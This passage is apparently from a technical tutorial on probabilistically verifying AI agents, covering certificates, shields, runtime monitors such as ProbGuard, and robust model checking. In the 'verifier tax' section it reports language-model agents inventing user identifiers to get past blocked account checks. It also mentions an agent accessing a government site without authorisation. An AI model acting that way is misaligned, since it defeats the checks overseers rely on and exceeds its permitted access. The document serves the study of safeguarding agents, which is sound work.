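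Starting with smaller boxes compensates for this growth, but the number of boxes rises quickly. To keep the sides of each box at or below 1 after seven steps, the checker has to cut each side of the starting square into 12 parts, giving 144 boxes. With four variables and the same growth, it needs about 21,000. For 20 steps, it needs about a million boxes with two variables and a trillion with four.

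Assuming the worst piece adds to the problem. If the region at every step contains some point with a 20% risk of failure, the bound reaches 79% after seven steps and 99% after 20, even if no real run visits those points. A high bound may therefore only mean that the regions are too coarse. Bacci and Parker note that even the "lower" value from their interval model isn't necessarily a lower bound on the real failure probability. If an engineer simulates the controller thousands of times from across the starting region and it never fails, a bound of 0.63 is probably loose.

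Better abstractions can reduce the looseness. In *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, Nazeri and Soudjani (2026) learn an interval MDP from noisy observations of a system. The model is factored, so it describes the variables separately instead of storing a range for every pair of regions. Compared with a leading unfactored method, their method raised the guaranteed probability of meeting the requirement by up to 25 percentage points and used up to 23 times less memory. The test systems included a pendulum and a planar robot with four state variables.

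### Certificate functions

A certificate function can prove a bound for all future steps without following the regions from one step to the next. It gives every state a number, which must be low at the start, high in unsafe states, and expected to fall at each step until the system reaches its goal. Similarly, a gambler who starts with £1 and plays only unfavourable games has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20.

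Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, use a certificate called a reach-avoid supermartingale. To prove that a system reaches its goal without entering an unsafe state with probability at least ρ, a function V with no negative values must meet three conditions:

- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
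- V is at least 1/(1 − ρ) in every unsafe state.
- In every other state where V is below 1/(1 − ρ), except in the goal, the expected value of V after one step is lower by at least some fixed amount ε > 0.

The third condition also rules out wandering around forever, because V can't keep falling without becoming negative.

The software agent that always chooses fast has a certificate for ρ = 0.95, so V must be at least 20 in harm:

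| State | V | Expected V after one step |
|---|---|---|
| planning | 1 | 0.9 × 0.52 + 0.1 × 4.85 = 0.953 |
| editing | 0.52 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 |
| privileged | 4.85 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.8 |
| done (goal) | 0 | no condition |
| harm (unsafe) | 20 | no condition |

These values, divided by 20, are close to the guessed upper bounds used earlier to prove the 5% limit on harm. With this certificate, the expected value also falls by at least 0.02 in each of the first three states, which proves that the agent finishes its task with probability at least 95%.

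With continuous states, the certificate is usually a polynomial or a neural network. Badings and colleagues alternate between a learner, which trains the certificate network, and a verifier, which checks the conditions on a grid of cells. The verifier uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change, to extend the result at each cell's centre to the whole cell. If a condition fails, the verifier either makes the cell smaller or sends its centre back to the learner as a counterexample.

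High probabilities make this difficult. For ρ = 0.999999, V must rise from 1 to a million between the starting states and the unsafe ones, and a function that steep needs tiny cells. Badings and colleagues instead train the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to about 14, and compute tighter Lipschitz constants. Their method proved a probability of 99.9999% on all four tasks with two state variables, in about three minutes or less on average. Their version of an earlier method, run on the same machine, reached only 80% on the pendulum. With three variables, the new method proved 99.99% for a planar robot in about seven minutes. With four, it reached 99.99% within 90 minutes in only five of ten attempts.

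### Training the controller and certificate together

Badings and colleagues' learner also adjusts the controller, so the proof applies to the adjusted network and not necessarily to the original. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) train a neural controller and its certificate together for systems in continuous time with constant random disturbances. They divide the state space into cells, compute the worst possible violation of the certificate conditions in each, and train both networks to reduce the total. When the total reaches zero, the certificate is valid everywhere in the state space considered. The method guaranteed a probability of at least 95% on four systems with two or three variables. It took about five minutes for the pendulum and almost 23 hours for a tilt-rotor aircraft changing from near-hover to forward flight.

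Kong and colleagues found certificates for a simpler random process with up to five variables, without training a controller. This took 71 minutes for four variables and 32 hours for five. For ten variables, they checked the conditions only at a million random points, which took about 94 seconds. This check shows, with very high confidence, that the conditions hold in all but about 0.013% of the state space, as measured by the sampling distribution. The reported success probability of over 99.999% is guaranteed only if the conditions also hold in the remaining part, which can matter a great deal despite its size if most runs pass through it.

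| Method | State variables | Guarantee | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSAIC (Bacci and Parker) | up to 4 | upper bound on failure | 7 steps |
| Interval MDPs (Bacci and Parker) | up to 4 | upper bound on failure | 6 to 20 steps |
| Logarithmic certificates (Badings and colleagues) | 3; 4 in half the attempts | at least 99.99% success | none |
| Controller and certificate together (Kong and colleagues) | up to 3 | at least 95% success | none |
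| Certificate only, all cells (Kong and colleagues) | up to 5 | at least 95% success | none |
| Certificate only, random points (Kong and colleagues) | 10 | conditions hold in nearly all of the state space | none |

The table covers different systems, so it doesn't rank the methods. A system with three variables and complicated dynamics can be harder to check than one with five variables and simple dynamics.

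Two other papers from 2026 try to make certificates easier to find. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) uses sum-of-squares optimisation to search for suitable polynomials. For a given controller, this problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. The certificates can also change over time, which suits requirements with a deadline. Kong and colleagues point out that sum-of-squares methods scale poorly.

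*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) derives a certificate from the value function, which many reinforcement-learning methods already estimate. The value function gives the expected total future reward from each state under a policy, with later rewards counting less. With a suitable reward for reaching the goal, this value rises on average as the system approaches the goal, so a constant minus the value falls on average, as a certificate must. The proof covers continuous states and any LTL requirement, but only if the policy meets the requirement with probability 1. The experiments used a small grid world, where the researchers could compute the value function by solving equations and check the results with PRISM. A neural network's approximation of the value function might violate the certificate conditions in some states, so an engineer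 would still have to verify it over the whole state space.

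## Checking while the system runs

The risk of harm changes during a run. For the software agent that always chooses fast, the probability of harm is 4.3% at the start, falls to 2.1% while the agent edits files, and rises to 23% when it runs a privileged command. A program that runs alongside the agent can look up the current probability and act on it. A shield checks each action before the agent takes it, and blocks or replaces actions that are too risky. A runtime monitor follows the run and raises an alert or intervenes when the risk passes a limit.

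### Shields

To build a shield, an engineer computes, for every action in every state, the probability of staying safe if the system takes that action now and the safest available actions from then on. A model checker already produces these probabilities when it minimises the probability of harm in an MDP. In the planning state, they are 97.8% for fast and 99.6% for careful, so a shield with a 99% threshold blocks fast, and one with a 97% threshold allows both actions.

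The earliest shields for reinforcement learning had no such threshold. They used a model of the environment, known in advance, to keep the system out of unsafe states altogether. This kind of shield would have to block both of the software agent's actions, because either can lead to a privileged command and then to harm.

A threshold on single actions doesn't limit the risk of the whole run. The value of 97.8% for fast is the probability of staying safe if the agent is careful afterwards. But a shield with a threshold of 97% allows fast on every visit to planning, and an agent that always takes it stays safe with a probability of only 95.7%.

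The shield can instead track how much risk the run has left. If the limit on harm is 3%, choosing fast on the first visit to planning uses about 2.03 percentage points for the 10% chance of a privileged command. The other 0.97 points cover the 90% of runs that move to editing. Half of those finish safely and the other half, 45% of all runs, return to planning. A run that returns therefore has 0.97/0.45, or about 2.15%, left. Choosing fast again would need at least 2.21%, so the shield allows only careful from then on. The total risk of the run is about 2.2%.

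### Sampling futures from a learned world model

These calculations need an MDP, which many environments don't have. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a world model, a neural network that learns from experience to predict what follows an action. Their shield works as follows:

1. The agent's ordinary policy proposes an action.
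2. The shield simulates 512 futures in the world model. Each starts with the proposed action and continues with the ordinary policy for 15 steps.
3. Other trained networks estimate whether each future breaks a safety rule, including in the 15 steps after the simulation stops.
4. If at least 99% of the futures are safe, the action goes ahead. Otherwise a backup policy, trained only to avoid violations, chooses the action.

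The shield in effect performs statistical model checking of P≥0.9 [G≤30 safe] before every action. It requires an estimated probability of at least 0.99, rather than 0.9, to allow for an error of 0.09 in the estimate.

If the world model were perfect, 512 futures would keep the error below 0.09 with 99.95% confidence. For a learned model, Goodall and Belardinelli prove a weaker bound, which gives about 75% confidence for the same number of futures. The bound also requires the learned and real next-state distributions to differ by at most 0.003 in every state. For a model as small as the five-state software agent, their formula requires about 17 million observations of each action in each state to establish this with 95% confidence.

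They tested the method on five Atari games, with one training run of 10 million steps per game. The shielded agent committed 21% to 97% fewer safety violations during training than the same agent without a shield, and its best scores were about the same or higher. It still committed 10,936 violations in the game with the largest reduction, partly because the world model and the backup policy start out untrained. Goodall and Belardinelli had already tried the idea with an older world model in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023), but their bounds assumed perfect predictions.

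### Shields with stricter guarantees

Later work recovered strict guarantees by assuming more about the environment. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires a finite MDP with known safety dynamics. Its shield uses value iteration to keep the risk within the limit both during and after training. It also preserves the best policy that meets the limit, so an agent that trains behind the shield can still find it.

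If the probabilities are unknown, a shield built from plain estimates can fail. Suppose the engineer has seen ten privileged commands, each of which had a 0.2 probability of causing harm. There is an 11% chance that none of them did, in which case the estimated risk would be zero and the shield would allow fast without restriction. The 95% upper bound on the probability of harm from the same data is about 0.26. With that value, fast is 97.1% safe, and a shield with a 99% threshold still blocks it.

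*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds shields from ranges of probabilities. In its experiments, these shields kept the system within the safety limit, while shields built from the most likely probabilities didn't. With few samples the ranges are wide, so the shield blocks many safe actions.

More data would narrow the ranges, but a shield that blocks the action *fast* also prevents the agent from collecting data about that action. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) estimate the probabilities while the agent explores and recompute the shield from the new estimates (*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*). They name two difficulties, deciding when to recompute and balancing exploration against safety.

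### ProbGuard: a Markov chain learned from recorded runs

A shield has to know what each action can lead to, which is hard for a language-model agent that writes its own commands. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *PROBGUARD*, describe a monitor that only needs to observe states. They revised the paper in 2026. ProbGuard builds its model before deployment and consults it during each run:

1. An engineer chooses predicates, which are facts that are true or false at any moment. For a household robot, these could be "the stove is on", "the robot is in the kitchen" and "the robot has been away for at least 10 minutes". Each possible combination of answers is one state.
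2. ProbGuard converts recorded runs into sequences of these states and counts how often each state follows another.
3. It turns the counts into transition probabilities, which gives a Markov chain.
4. During a run, it determines the current state and looks up P=? [G ¬unsafe], the probability that the rest of the run stays safe.
5. If this probability is below a threshold θ, ProbGuard intervenes. It can stop the run or add a warning to the agent's prompt.

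A higher θ makes the monitor stricter. In one example, the robot plans to leave the kitchen while the stove is on, and the chain gives a 0.86 probability of staying safe. This is below the θ of 0.9, so ProbGuard adds the broken rule, the current state and the risky transition to the prompt. The language model then plans again, though it may still ignore the warning.

The counts need smoothing because a few runs can easily miss a rare transition. If n(s, t) is the number of recorded steps from s to t, n(s) is the total number of steps out of s, and k(s) is the number of next states that the engineer considers possible, the estimate is

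(n(s, t) + 1) / (n(s) + k(s))

For the software agent that always chooses fast, there is a 27% chance that 30 recorded runs contain no harm at all. Such a recording might look like this:

| Transition | Count | Without smoothing | With smoothing | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| planning → editing | 58 | 0.906 | 0.894 | 0.9 |
| planning → privileged | 6 | 0.094 | 0.106 | 0.1 |
| editing → planning | 28 | 0.483 | 0.483 | 0.5 |
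| editing → done | 30 | 0.517 | 0.517 | 0.5 |
| privileged → planning | 6 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.8 |
| privileged → harm | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.2 |

Without smoothing, the chain contains no path to harm, so the monitor never intervenes. Smoothing raises the probability of harm to 2.8% from the planning state and 15% from the privileged state, so a monitor with θ = 0.9 intervenes whenever the agent is in the privileged state.

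Smoothing can overstate or understate the risk, depending on which transitions the engineer considers possible. If the list also includes a direct step from editing to harm, smoothing gives this step a probability of 1.6%, although it never happens. This doubles the estimated risk from planning to 5.8%.

ProbGuard uses PRISM to compute the probabilities, which took 430 milliseconds per decision. Because the chain stays the same during a run, the monitor can compute the answer for every state in advance and look it up. This takes less than 50 milliseconds for chains with up to 32 states, much less time than a query to a language model.

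The chain describes how runs from the current state usually continued in the recordings. Unlike a shield, it doesn't contain the actions the agent could have taken, so a low probability of staying safe doesn't show which action would be safer. The probability also no longer applies exactly once a warning has changed the agent's behaviour.

### Traffic laws as monitors

Wang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules. Apollo contains no language model, but ProbGuard needs only a sequence of states, such as the car's speed, the distance to the car in front and the colour of the traffic light.

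Many traffic laws give the driver a limited time to react. Under one rule, the car must start moving within 100 time steps (10 seconds in Apollo) after the light turns green and the way is clear. ProbGuard adds a counter to the Markov chain, like the deadline counter for the software agent, except that this one counts down from 100.

The countdown has 103 states for this rule: idle, violation and the 101 values from 100 to 0. It runs alongside the car, so a car with one second left can have a different risk from one with nine seconds left, even when both are stopped at the same light.

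The experiments used three rules with a time limit and one without:

| Rule | Requirement | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow light | stop after seeing a yellow light and a stop line | 10 s |
| Red light | stop when critically close to a red light | 0.2 s |
| Traffic jam | stop when the car ahead is slow or stopped, or a junction is imminent | 20 s |
| Collision | never collide | none |

The countdown, as printed in the paper, accepts a response one step after the deadline. The extra tenth of a second hardly matters for the yellow light, but it extends the red light's limit from 0.2 to 0.3 seconds.

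### Fewer unsafe runs, but also fewer completed tasks

For the household tests, Wang and colleagues used a simulated robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024. ProbGuard learned a separate chain for each task from 30 recorded runs.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop at θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop at θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
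| Stop at θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop at θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Re-prompt at θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping runs at θ = 0.9 prevents almost all unsafe runs, but the robot completes only about one task in ten, and at least 87% of runs end with neither harm nor a completed task. At this threshold, ProbGuard reduced unsafe runs by 94% and completed tasks by 82%. A monitor that stopped runs at random would reduce the two by about equal percentages, so ProbGuard did distinguish dangerous runs from harmless ones, but it also stopped most of the harmless ones.

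In these results, re-prompting led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than stopping at θ = 0.5. It still left one run in seven unsafe, which is far too many if an unsafe run can start a fire.

According to the paper's abstract, re-prompting retained 80.4% of the baseline task completion. This is the completion rate with re-prompting (47.74%) divided by the baseline rate (59.38%), so the robot completed slightly less than half of its tasks with re-prompting. Dantas and colleagues mistakenly give 80.4% as the completion rate in their survey.

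Because each task had its own chain, the results don't show how well the monitor works on a task with no recorded runs. An engineer would first have to record runs of the new task without protection, preferably in a simulator.

### Early warnings and false alarms in driving

For driving, Wang and colleagues mainly measured how long before a violation ProbGuard raised an alarm. They chose seven scenarios that lead to violations, and measured false alarms separately on safe runs.

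| Scenario | Warning at θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Yellow light | 15.84 s | 15.84 s | 15.84 s |
| 2. Red light | 13.41 s | 13.41 s | 13.41 s |
| 3. Collision | 0.34 s | 1.76 s | 23.87 s |
| 4. Red light | 0.01 s | 0.01 s | 15.15 s |
| 5. Red light | 6.22 s | 9.33 s | 21.06 s |
| 6. Collision | 12.57 s | 23.02 s | 38.66 s |
| 7. Traffic jam | 0.77 s | 0.77 s | 0.77 s |
| **False alarms on safe runs** | **0%** | **75%** | **100%** |

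The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at θ = 0.7, where every safe run also triggered an alarm. Sounding an alarm at the start of every run would give even longer warnings and also detect every violation. Only the results for θ = 0.3 are evidence that the monitor can separate dangerous runs from safe ones.

At that threshold, ProbGuard raised an alarm before all seven violations, but some alarms came too late to be useful. The monitor takes about 0.1 seconds to compute the risk, ten times as long as the warning time in scenario 4. Wang and colleagues suggest running it only every 0.5 to 1 second to save computing time, but the wait between checks could also use up the 0.34 seconds of warning in scenario 3.

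Scenario 3, a difficult left turn, shows why the threshold matters. In one state of its chain, a slow car with nothing in its way has a 47% risk of collision, so its probability of staying safe is 0.53. If another vehicle has priority, the risk is 57% and the probability of staying safe is 0.43. With θ = 0.3, neither state triggers an alarm, with θ = 0.5 only the second does, and with θ = 0.7 both do. These risks are far higher than in ordinary driving because the scenarios were designed to cause violations. A chain learned from such runs may overstate the risk elsewhere, which could explain some of the false alarms.

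The comparison with REDriver, an earlier monitor for Apollo, is less clear than the paper suggests. At θ = 0.3, ProbGuard's warnings were longer than those of REDriver's strictest setting in two scenarios, equally long in two and shorter in three. Wang and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for REDriver, so either monitor could be the better one.

### How accurate a chain from 30 traces can be

The paper proves that ProbGuard's estimates are reliable if it has recorded enough runs, or "traces". The estimated probability of staying safe is then within ε of the true one with confidence 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, Wang and colleagues calculate these requirements:

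| Application | Traces required | Traces used |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, without smoothing | 185 to 1,016 | 30 |
| Household robot, with smoothing | 530 to about 100,000 | 30 |

Therefore, none of the tested monitors has the guarantee. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they wanted to test whether the monitor is useful with a realistic amount of data. The table of unsafe runs and the warning times are evidence that it can be, but they are measurements from particular simulations rather than proofs.

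Hoeffding's bound also gives 185 traces for estimating a single probability to within 0.1. With 30 traces, the bound only keeps the error below 0.25, so an estimate of 0.9 could mean a true probability of 0.65. The estimate may be even less reliable in states that few traces visit. In the software agent example, the 30 runs contain only six privileged commands.

Even with enough traces, an error of 0.1 would be large for a strict monitor. If θ is 0.9, a state with an estimated probability of exactly 0.9 could have a risk of harm anywhere from 0% to 20%.

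### Why long self-loops make the guarantee impractical

The requirements for the two applications differ because Wang and colleagues used a different kind of guarantee for each. For the household robot, they bounded the error in every transition probability and then calculated how much these errors can change the final answer. The conditioning number, B, is the factor by which small errors can grow in this second step.

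Self-loops can make B very large. The system in the earlier example moves to harm or to a safe final state with probability 5·10⁻⁸ each and otherwise stays where it is, so its probability of harm is 0.5. Changing the two probabilities to 6·10⁻⁸ and 4·10⁻⁸ raises the probability of harm to 0.6. An error of 10⁻⁸ in each transition probability therefore causes an error of 0.1 in the answer, which is ten million times as large.

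Driving produces many self-loops because Apollo records ten states per second and the predicates hardly ever change from one state to the next. Wang and colleagues report self-loops with probabilities above 99.9%, transitions between states with probabilities below 10⁻⁵, and conditioning numbers between 10⁷ and 10⁸. A household task keeps moving through stages such as picking up an object, opening a cupboard and putting the object inside. Its conditioning number is between 1 and 481.

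The required number of visits to each state grows with the square of B. Wang and colleagues take the formula from Bazille, Genest and colleagues (2020):

n ≥ (1.1 × B)² × (2/ε²) × ln(2/δ′) × [1/4 − (m − 2ε/3)²]

Here δ′ is δ divided by the number of states, and m is the largest difference between 1/2 and an observed transition frequency from that state. For a chain with five states, ε = 0.1, B = 10⁷ and a self-loop probability close to 1, this gives about 8·10¹⁵ visits to the state. At ten steps per second, recording them would take 25 million years.

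The requirement of 100,000 traces for the household robot may also be too low. For B = 481, the formula gives a minimum of 15 million visits to every state, so each trace would have to visit every state about 150 times.

For driving, Wang and colleagues therefore used the raw frequencies without smoothing. This removes B from the calculation and reduces the number of traces needed to between 185 and 1,016. However, the guarantee then covers only the probability of reaching a violation, and any transition missing from the traces has an estimated probability of zero.

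### What the predicates leave out

All these bounds assume that the next state depends only on the current one. This assumption often fails because the predicates leave out information that affects the next state.

Under the rule that the robot must not leave the kitchen for 10 minutes or more while the stove is on, the predicate "away for at least 10 minutes" is false both when the robot has just left and when it has been away for nine minutes. Suppose half of the robot's errands take two minutes and the rest take more than ten. When the robot leaves, the risk of a violation is 50%. If it hasn't returned after three minutes, it must be on one of the longer errands, so a violation is certain unless something intervenes.

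A Markov chain with one step per minute can't represent this. Each pair of one short and one long errand adds 12 minutes in the state "away, stove on" to the recordings. Ten of these minutes lead back to the same state, one leads to the kitchen and one to a violation. At every minute of every errand, the chain therefore gives a 50% risk that the errand will end in a violation. A monitor with θ = 0.3 never intervenes, even after nine minutes, and one with θ = 0.7 interrupts every errand, including the short ones.

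More traces wouldn't help, because the estimate is already correct for this chain. The engineer has to add a predicate that separates the two kinds of errand, such as "away for more than two minutes". But each new predicate can double the number of states, and the counts for all of them must come from the same recordings. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover errors caused by inadequate predicates.

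For a language-model agent, the missing history may be an instruction the agent read an hour ago or a failed command that changed its plan. To look for such effects, an engineer can group the recorded visits to a state by what happened before them. For example, if the robot's next step clearly depends on how long it has been away, the state needs to include that time.

The chain can also become outdated. ProbGuard doesn't update it during deployment, so a new version of the language model or a different mix of tasks requires new recordings.

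### When blocking unsafe actions isn't enough

ProbGuard's strictest setting prevented harm mainly by stopping the robot from finishing its task. Dantas and colleagues found a similar problem in their survey of 38 studies and call it the "verifier tax", after the title of a 2026 paper by Sah, Srivastava and colleagues. That paper tested agents based on two open-weight language models on τ-bench, a customer service simulation. The safety system blocked up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

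According to the survey, the main cause was that the agents looked for other ways to reach their goal. When the system blocked access to a customer's account, they invented user identifiers to get past the check. The system blocked these attempts too, and the agents kept trying new ones until the task failed.

An engineer should therefore measure both how many tasks the agent completes safely and how many unsafe actions the monitor blocks. The survey suggests that probabilistic monitors avoid the problem because they issue warnings instead of blocking actions. ProbGuard's results only partly support this, because re-prompting preserved most of the completed tasks but stopping the runs didn't.

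*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks each command before the agent runs it. If a command breaks a rule, Agent-C makes the language model generate a permitted alternative. For example, one rule requires the agent to identify a customer before opening an order, and to confirm that the order belongs to that customer. An invented identifier would fail this check.

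On τ-bench, agents with Agent-C followed the specified rules in every test. They also completed more tasks within the rules: 75.2% instead of 71.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 70.6% instead of 66.1% with GPT-5. The effect of enforcement on task completion depends heavily on the method. The open-weight model Qwen3-32B completed 25.5% of the retail tasks without protection, 53.3% with Agent-C, and only 9.6% with DynaGuard, which uses another language model to judge the agent's output.

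Agent-C checks whether the commands so far follow the rules, but doesn't estimate what is likely to happen later. It suits rules such as "identify the customer first", which a single command can break. It would be less useful for the stove example, where each step is harmless but the danger grows with time.

Dantas and colleagues rate how certain the evidence is with GRADE, a system from medical research. A claim starts at "High" and loses a level for each serious weakness, such as relying on a single study or testing only in a simulation. Seven of the survey's nine main claims, including those about the verifier tax and ProbGuard's early warnings, are rated "Very Low", the lowest level. This means that the true figure probably differs substantially from the reported one. The other two claims are rated "Moderate". The ratings are generous, since GRADE normally starts observational studies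 at "Low".

A single reviewer selected the survey's studies, and a repeated search later found ten earlier papers that met the criteria but were missing. One of them describes AgentGuard, which learns an MDP of an agent's behaviour during the run and applies probabilistic model checking to it. ProbGuard is the only study of this kind among the 38 that the survey included.

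## Judging what a passed check says about the real system

When a model checker returns "true" for P≤0.05 [F harm], it has proved only that the model satisfies the formula. The person deciding whether to deploy the agent wants to know that the real agent will cause harm in at most 5% of its runs. That follows from the proof only if the formula expresses the requirement, the model's probabilities are right, no important state or action is missing, the labels match reality, and the model still describes the agent and the people it deals with after deployment. The checker's output doesn't show whether these conditions hold, so a reviewer needs separate evidence for each.

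### How far each probability can move

The agent that always chooses fast causes harm with probability 4.26%, which is 0.74 percentage points below the 5% limit. Let q be the probability that a privileged command causes harm. With all other numbers unchanged, the probability of harm from planning is q/(4.5 + q). If the engineer knows only that q lies between 0.15 and 0.25, this probability lies between 3.23% and 5.26%. Because that range extends above the limit, the check at q = 0.2, although correct for that value, doesn't establish that the agent meets the limit.

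The table shows how far each transition probability can rise on its own before the risk exceeds 5%. In the last row, the added probability is taken from the transition to "done".

| Transition | Value in the model | Highest value that meets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| privileged → harm | 0.2 | 0.237 |
| planning → privileged | 0.1 | 0.116 |
| editing → planning | 0.5 | 0.578 |
| editing → harm | 0 | 0.0039 |

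Small errors can add up. If the probability of moving from planning to privileged is 0.11 and from privileged to harm is 0.22, each value is within its own limit, but together they give a risk of 5.2%.

A reviewer should therefore ask for the counts behind each probability. If 40 of 200 recorded privileged commands caused harm, the one-sided 95% upper limit on q is about 0.253, which is too high. With 80 of 400, the estimate is the same but the upper limit is about 0.236, just low enough. The agent uses 0.21 privileged commands per run on average, so recording 400 takes about 1,900 runs. The engineer could save time by starting test runs in the privileged state, but would then need evidence that those starting situations resemble the ones the agent reaches on its own.

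### Robust checking over ranges

Robust checking replaces uncertain probabilities with sets of possible values and computes the worst result. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe this as a game in which the agent picks actions and an adversary called "nature" picks the transition probabilities from the allowed set. The simplest version is an interval Markov model, which gives each probability a range. For the software agent, the range is 0.15 to 0.25 for privileged → harm and 0.75 to 0.85 for privileged → planning. A reviewer can quickly check such ranges. As *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) explains, the lower limits for transitions out of a state must add up to at most 1 and the upper limits to at least 1, or no valid set of probabilities fits the ranges.

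Every model in the set passes if the highest risk is within the limit, and every model fails if the lowest risk is above it. For the agent that always chooses fast, the limit lies between the lowest and highest risk, so some models pass and others fail. The engineer then needs more data or a safer agent. An agent that always chooses careful has a risk between 0.30% and 0.50% over the same range, so it passes even a 1% limit without further measurement.

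PRISM and Storm both implement robust value iteration, according to *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026). Checking PCTL properties takes polynomial time on interval MDPs, as it does on MDPs with exact transition probabilities.

Giving each probability its own range can make the result too pessimistic when two probabilities depend on the same unknown. Suppose an agent deletes the old copy of a file and then uploads a new one over the same connection. Each step succeeds with the same unknown probability v, between 0.2 and 0.8. The file is lost if the deletion succeeds and the upload fails, which has probability v(1 − v), or at most 0.25. With separate ranges for the two steps, the checker can combine a success probability of 0.8 for the deletion with 0.2 for the upload, giving a worst-case probability of 0.64.

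Suilen and colleagues call an uncertainty set "rectangular" if it has no such dependencies between states. They also distinguish static semantics, in which nature's earlier choices restrict its later ones, from dynamic semantics, in which nature can choose again on every visit to a state. The two give the same result for the software agent, because 0.25 is the worst value every time. Ignoring a dependency can't hide a risk, since the separate ranges still include the real combination, but it can make a safe system fail the check.

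A parametric Markov chain avoids this by writing transition probabilities as expressions with shared parameters, so v can appear in both steps. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that this makes checking harder. Even with a single parameter, deciding whether some value makes the chain satisfy a PCTL formula is NP-complete.

All models in an interval MDP have the same states and actions and differ only in their transition probabilities. Robust checking therefore accounts for uncertainty about these probabilities, but not for states or actions the modeller left out.

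### Missing states and transitions

A transition that the modeller left out has probability 0 in the model. In the running example, a direct step from editing to harm with probability just 0.4% would raise the risk above the limit.

An engineer who suspects that this step exists can include it in the model with a probability range that starts at 0. After 1,000 edits without harm, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 0.3%, and the overall risk is at most 4.8% if the other numbers are exact. After 500 edits, the bounds are 0.6% and 5.4%. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for LTL requirements, ranges that include 0 make checking similar to solving a game, and that the automaton for the formula must be able to make its choices step by step, without knowing the rest of the run.

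A passed check covers only the transitions that someone thought to include in the model. In Australia in 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed information on a government website without authorisation, according to the UK minister quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. A model limited to the sites an agent is supposed to use would not include that transition.

Learned models have the same weakness. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a delivery robot that trains mostly in a warehouse's main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. The robot has never encountered the forklifts that use the shortcut, so its world model predicts that the route is safe. Delgrange proposes that the verifier mark such routes as uncertified. For the software agent, an engineer could similarly add a state called "outside the model", have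 every unlisted command or unknown server lead to it, and count reaching it as harm.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "operational design domain" for the set of situations in which a system's guarantees were derived. The guarantees no longer apply outside this domain. A reviewer should ask for a written definition of it and a record of how often runs leave it. Even if every run that leaves ends in harm, the total risk is at most 4.26% plus the probability of leaving. To keep that total within 5%, the agent may leave in no more than about 0.7% of runs. About 400 runs without an exit would support this at 95% confidence, provided any exit would appear in the logs.

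### Perception and labels

The model contains the true state, but the agent receives only sensor readings or text. The people who label recorded runs can also make mistakes. Suppose reviewers labeled 80 of 400 privileged commands as harmful but missed another 20 because nobody noticed the deleted files until a week later. The true value of q is then 0.25, and the agent fails the 5% limit.

Someone who doesn't know the original labels can look for such errors by rechecking a sample of the "harmless" commands. With 20 errors among 320 commands, a sample of 100 would contain about six.

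For perception, the reviewer should ask how often the system mistakes each state for each of the others, as measured under the conditions of use. An average error rate isn't enough, since a component that recognises 99% of all servers might still miss every production server of one type. The engineer can add the measured errors to the model by having the policy choose its action from the perceived state while the transition depends on the true state.

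A detector for unfamiliar inputs doesn't replace this evidence. Bensalem and colleagues point out that such detectors identify inputs that differ from the training data, but don't determine whether the current situation is within the operational design domain. For example, an ordinary-looking command can run on a server that the safety analysis didn't cover.

### Policy updates after the check

A check of an induced chain applies only to the policy that induced it. If an update raises the probability of moving from the planning state to the privileged state from 10% to 12%, the risk rises to 5.2%. Adding a sentence to a language-model agent's prompt might be enough to cause this.

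A check over all policies in the MDP covers more updates. Any mixture of fast and careful has a risk of at most 4.26%, so the engineer doesn't need to repeat the check when an update changes only how often the agent picks each action. An update that adds a tool, or changes what the agent does when it picks fast, requires a new check. The reviewer should ask for proof, such as matching cryptographic hashes, that the deployed weights, prompt, settings and tools are the same ones used in the check. The reviewer should also ask for a rule about which changes trigger a new check.

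Delgrange suggests building on safe policy improvement, a method that keeps a set of world models consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it does better than the current one in all of them. Suppose the current rate of harm is 20%, and an update replaces privileged commands with a new command estimated to cause harm 10% of the time. If there have been so few tests that the new command's true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 30%, the method would reject the update until more tests had narrowed the range. Delgrange notes that the existing methods need extensive data and don't scale to general state spaces.

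### Opponents who adapt

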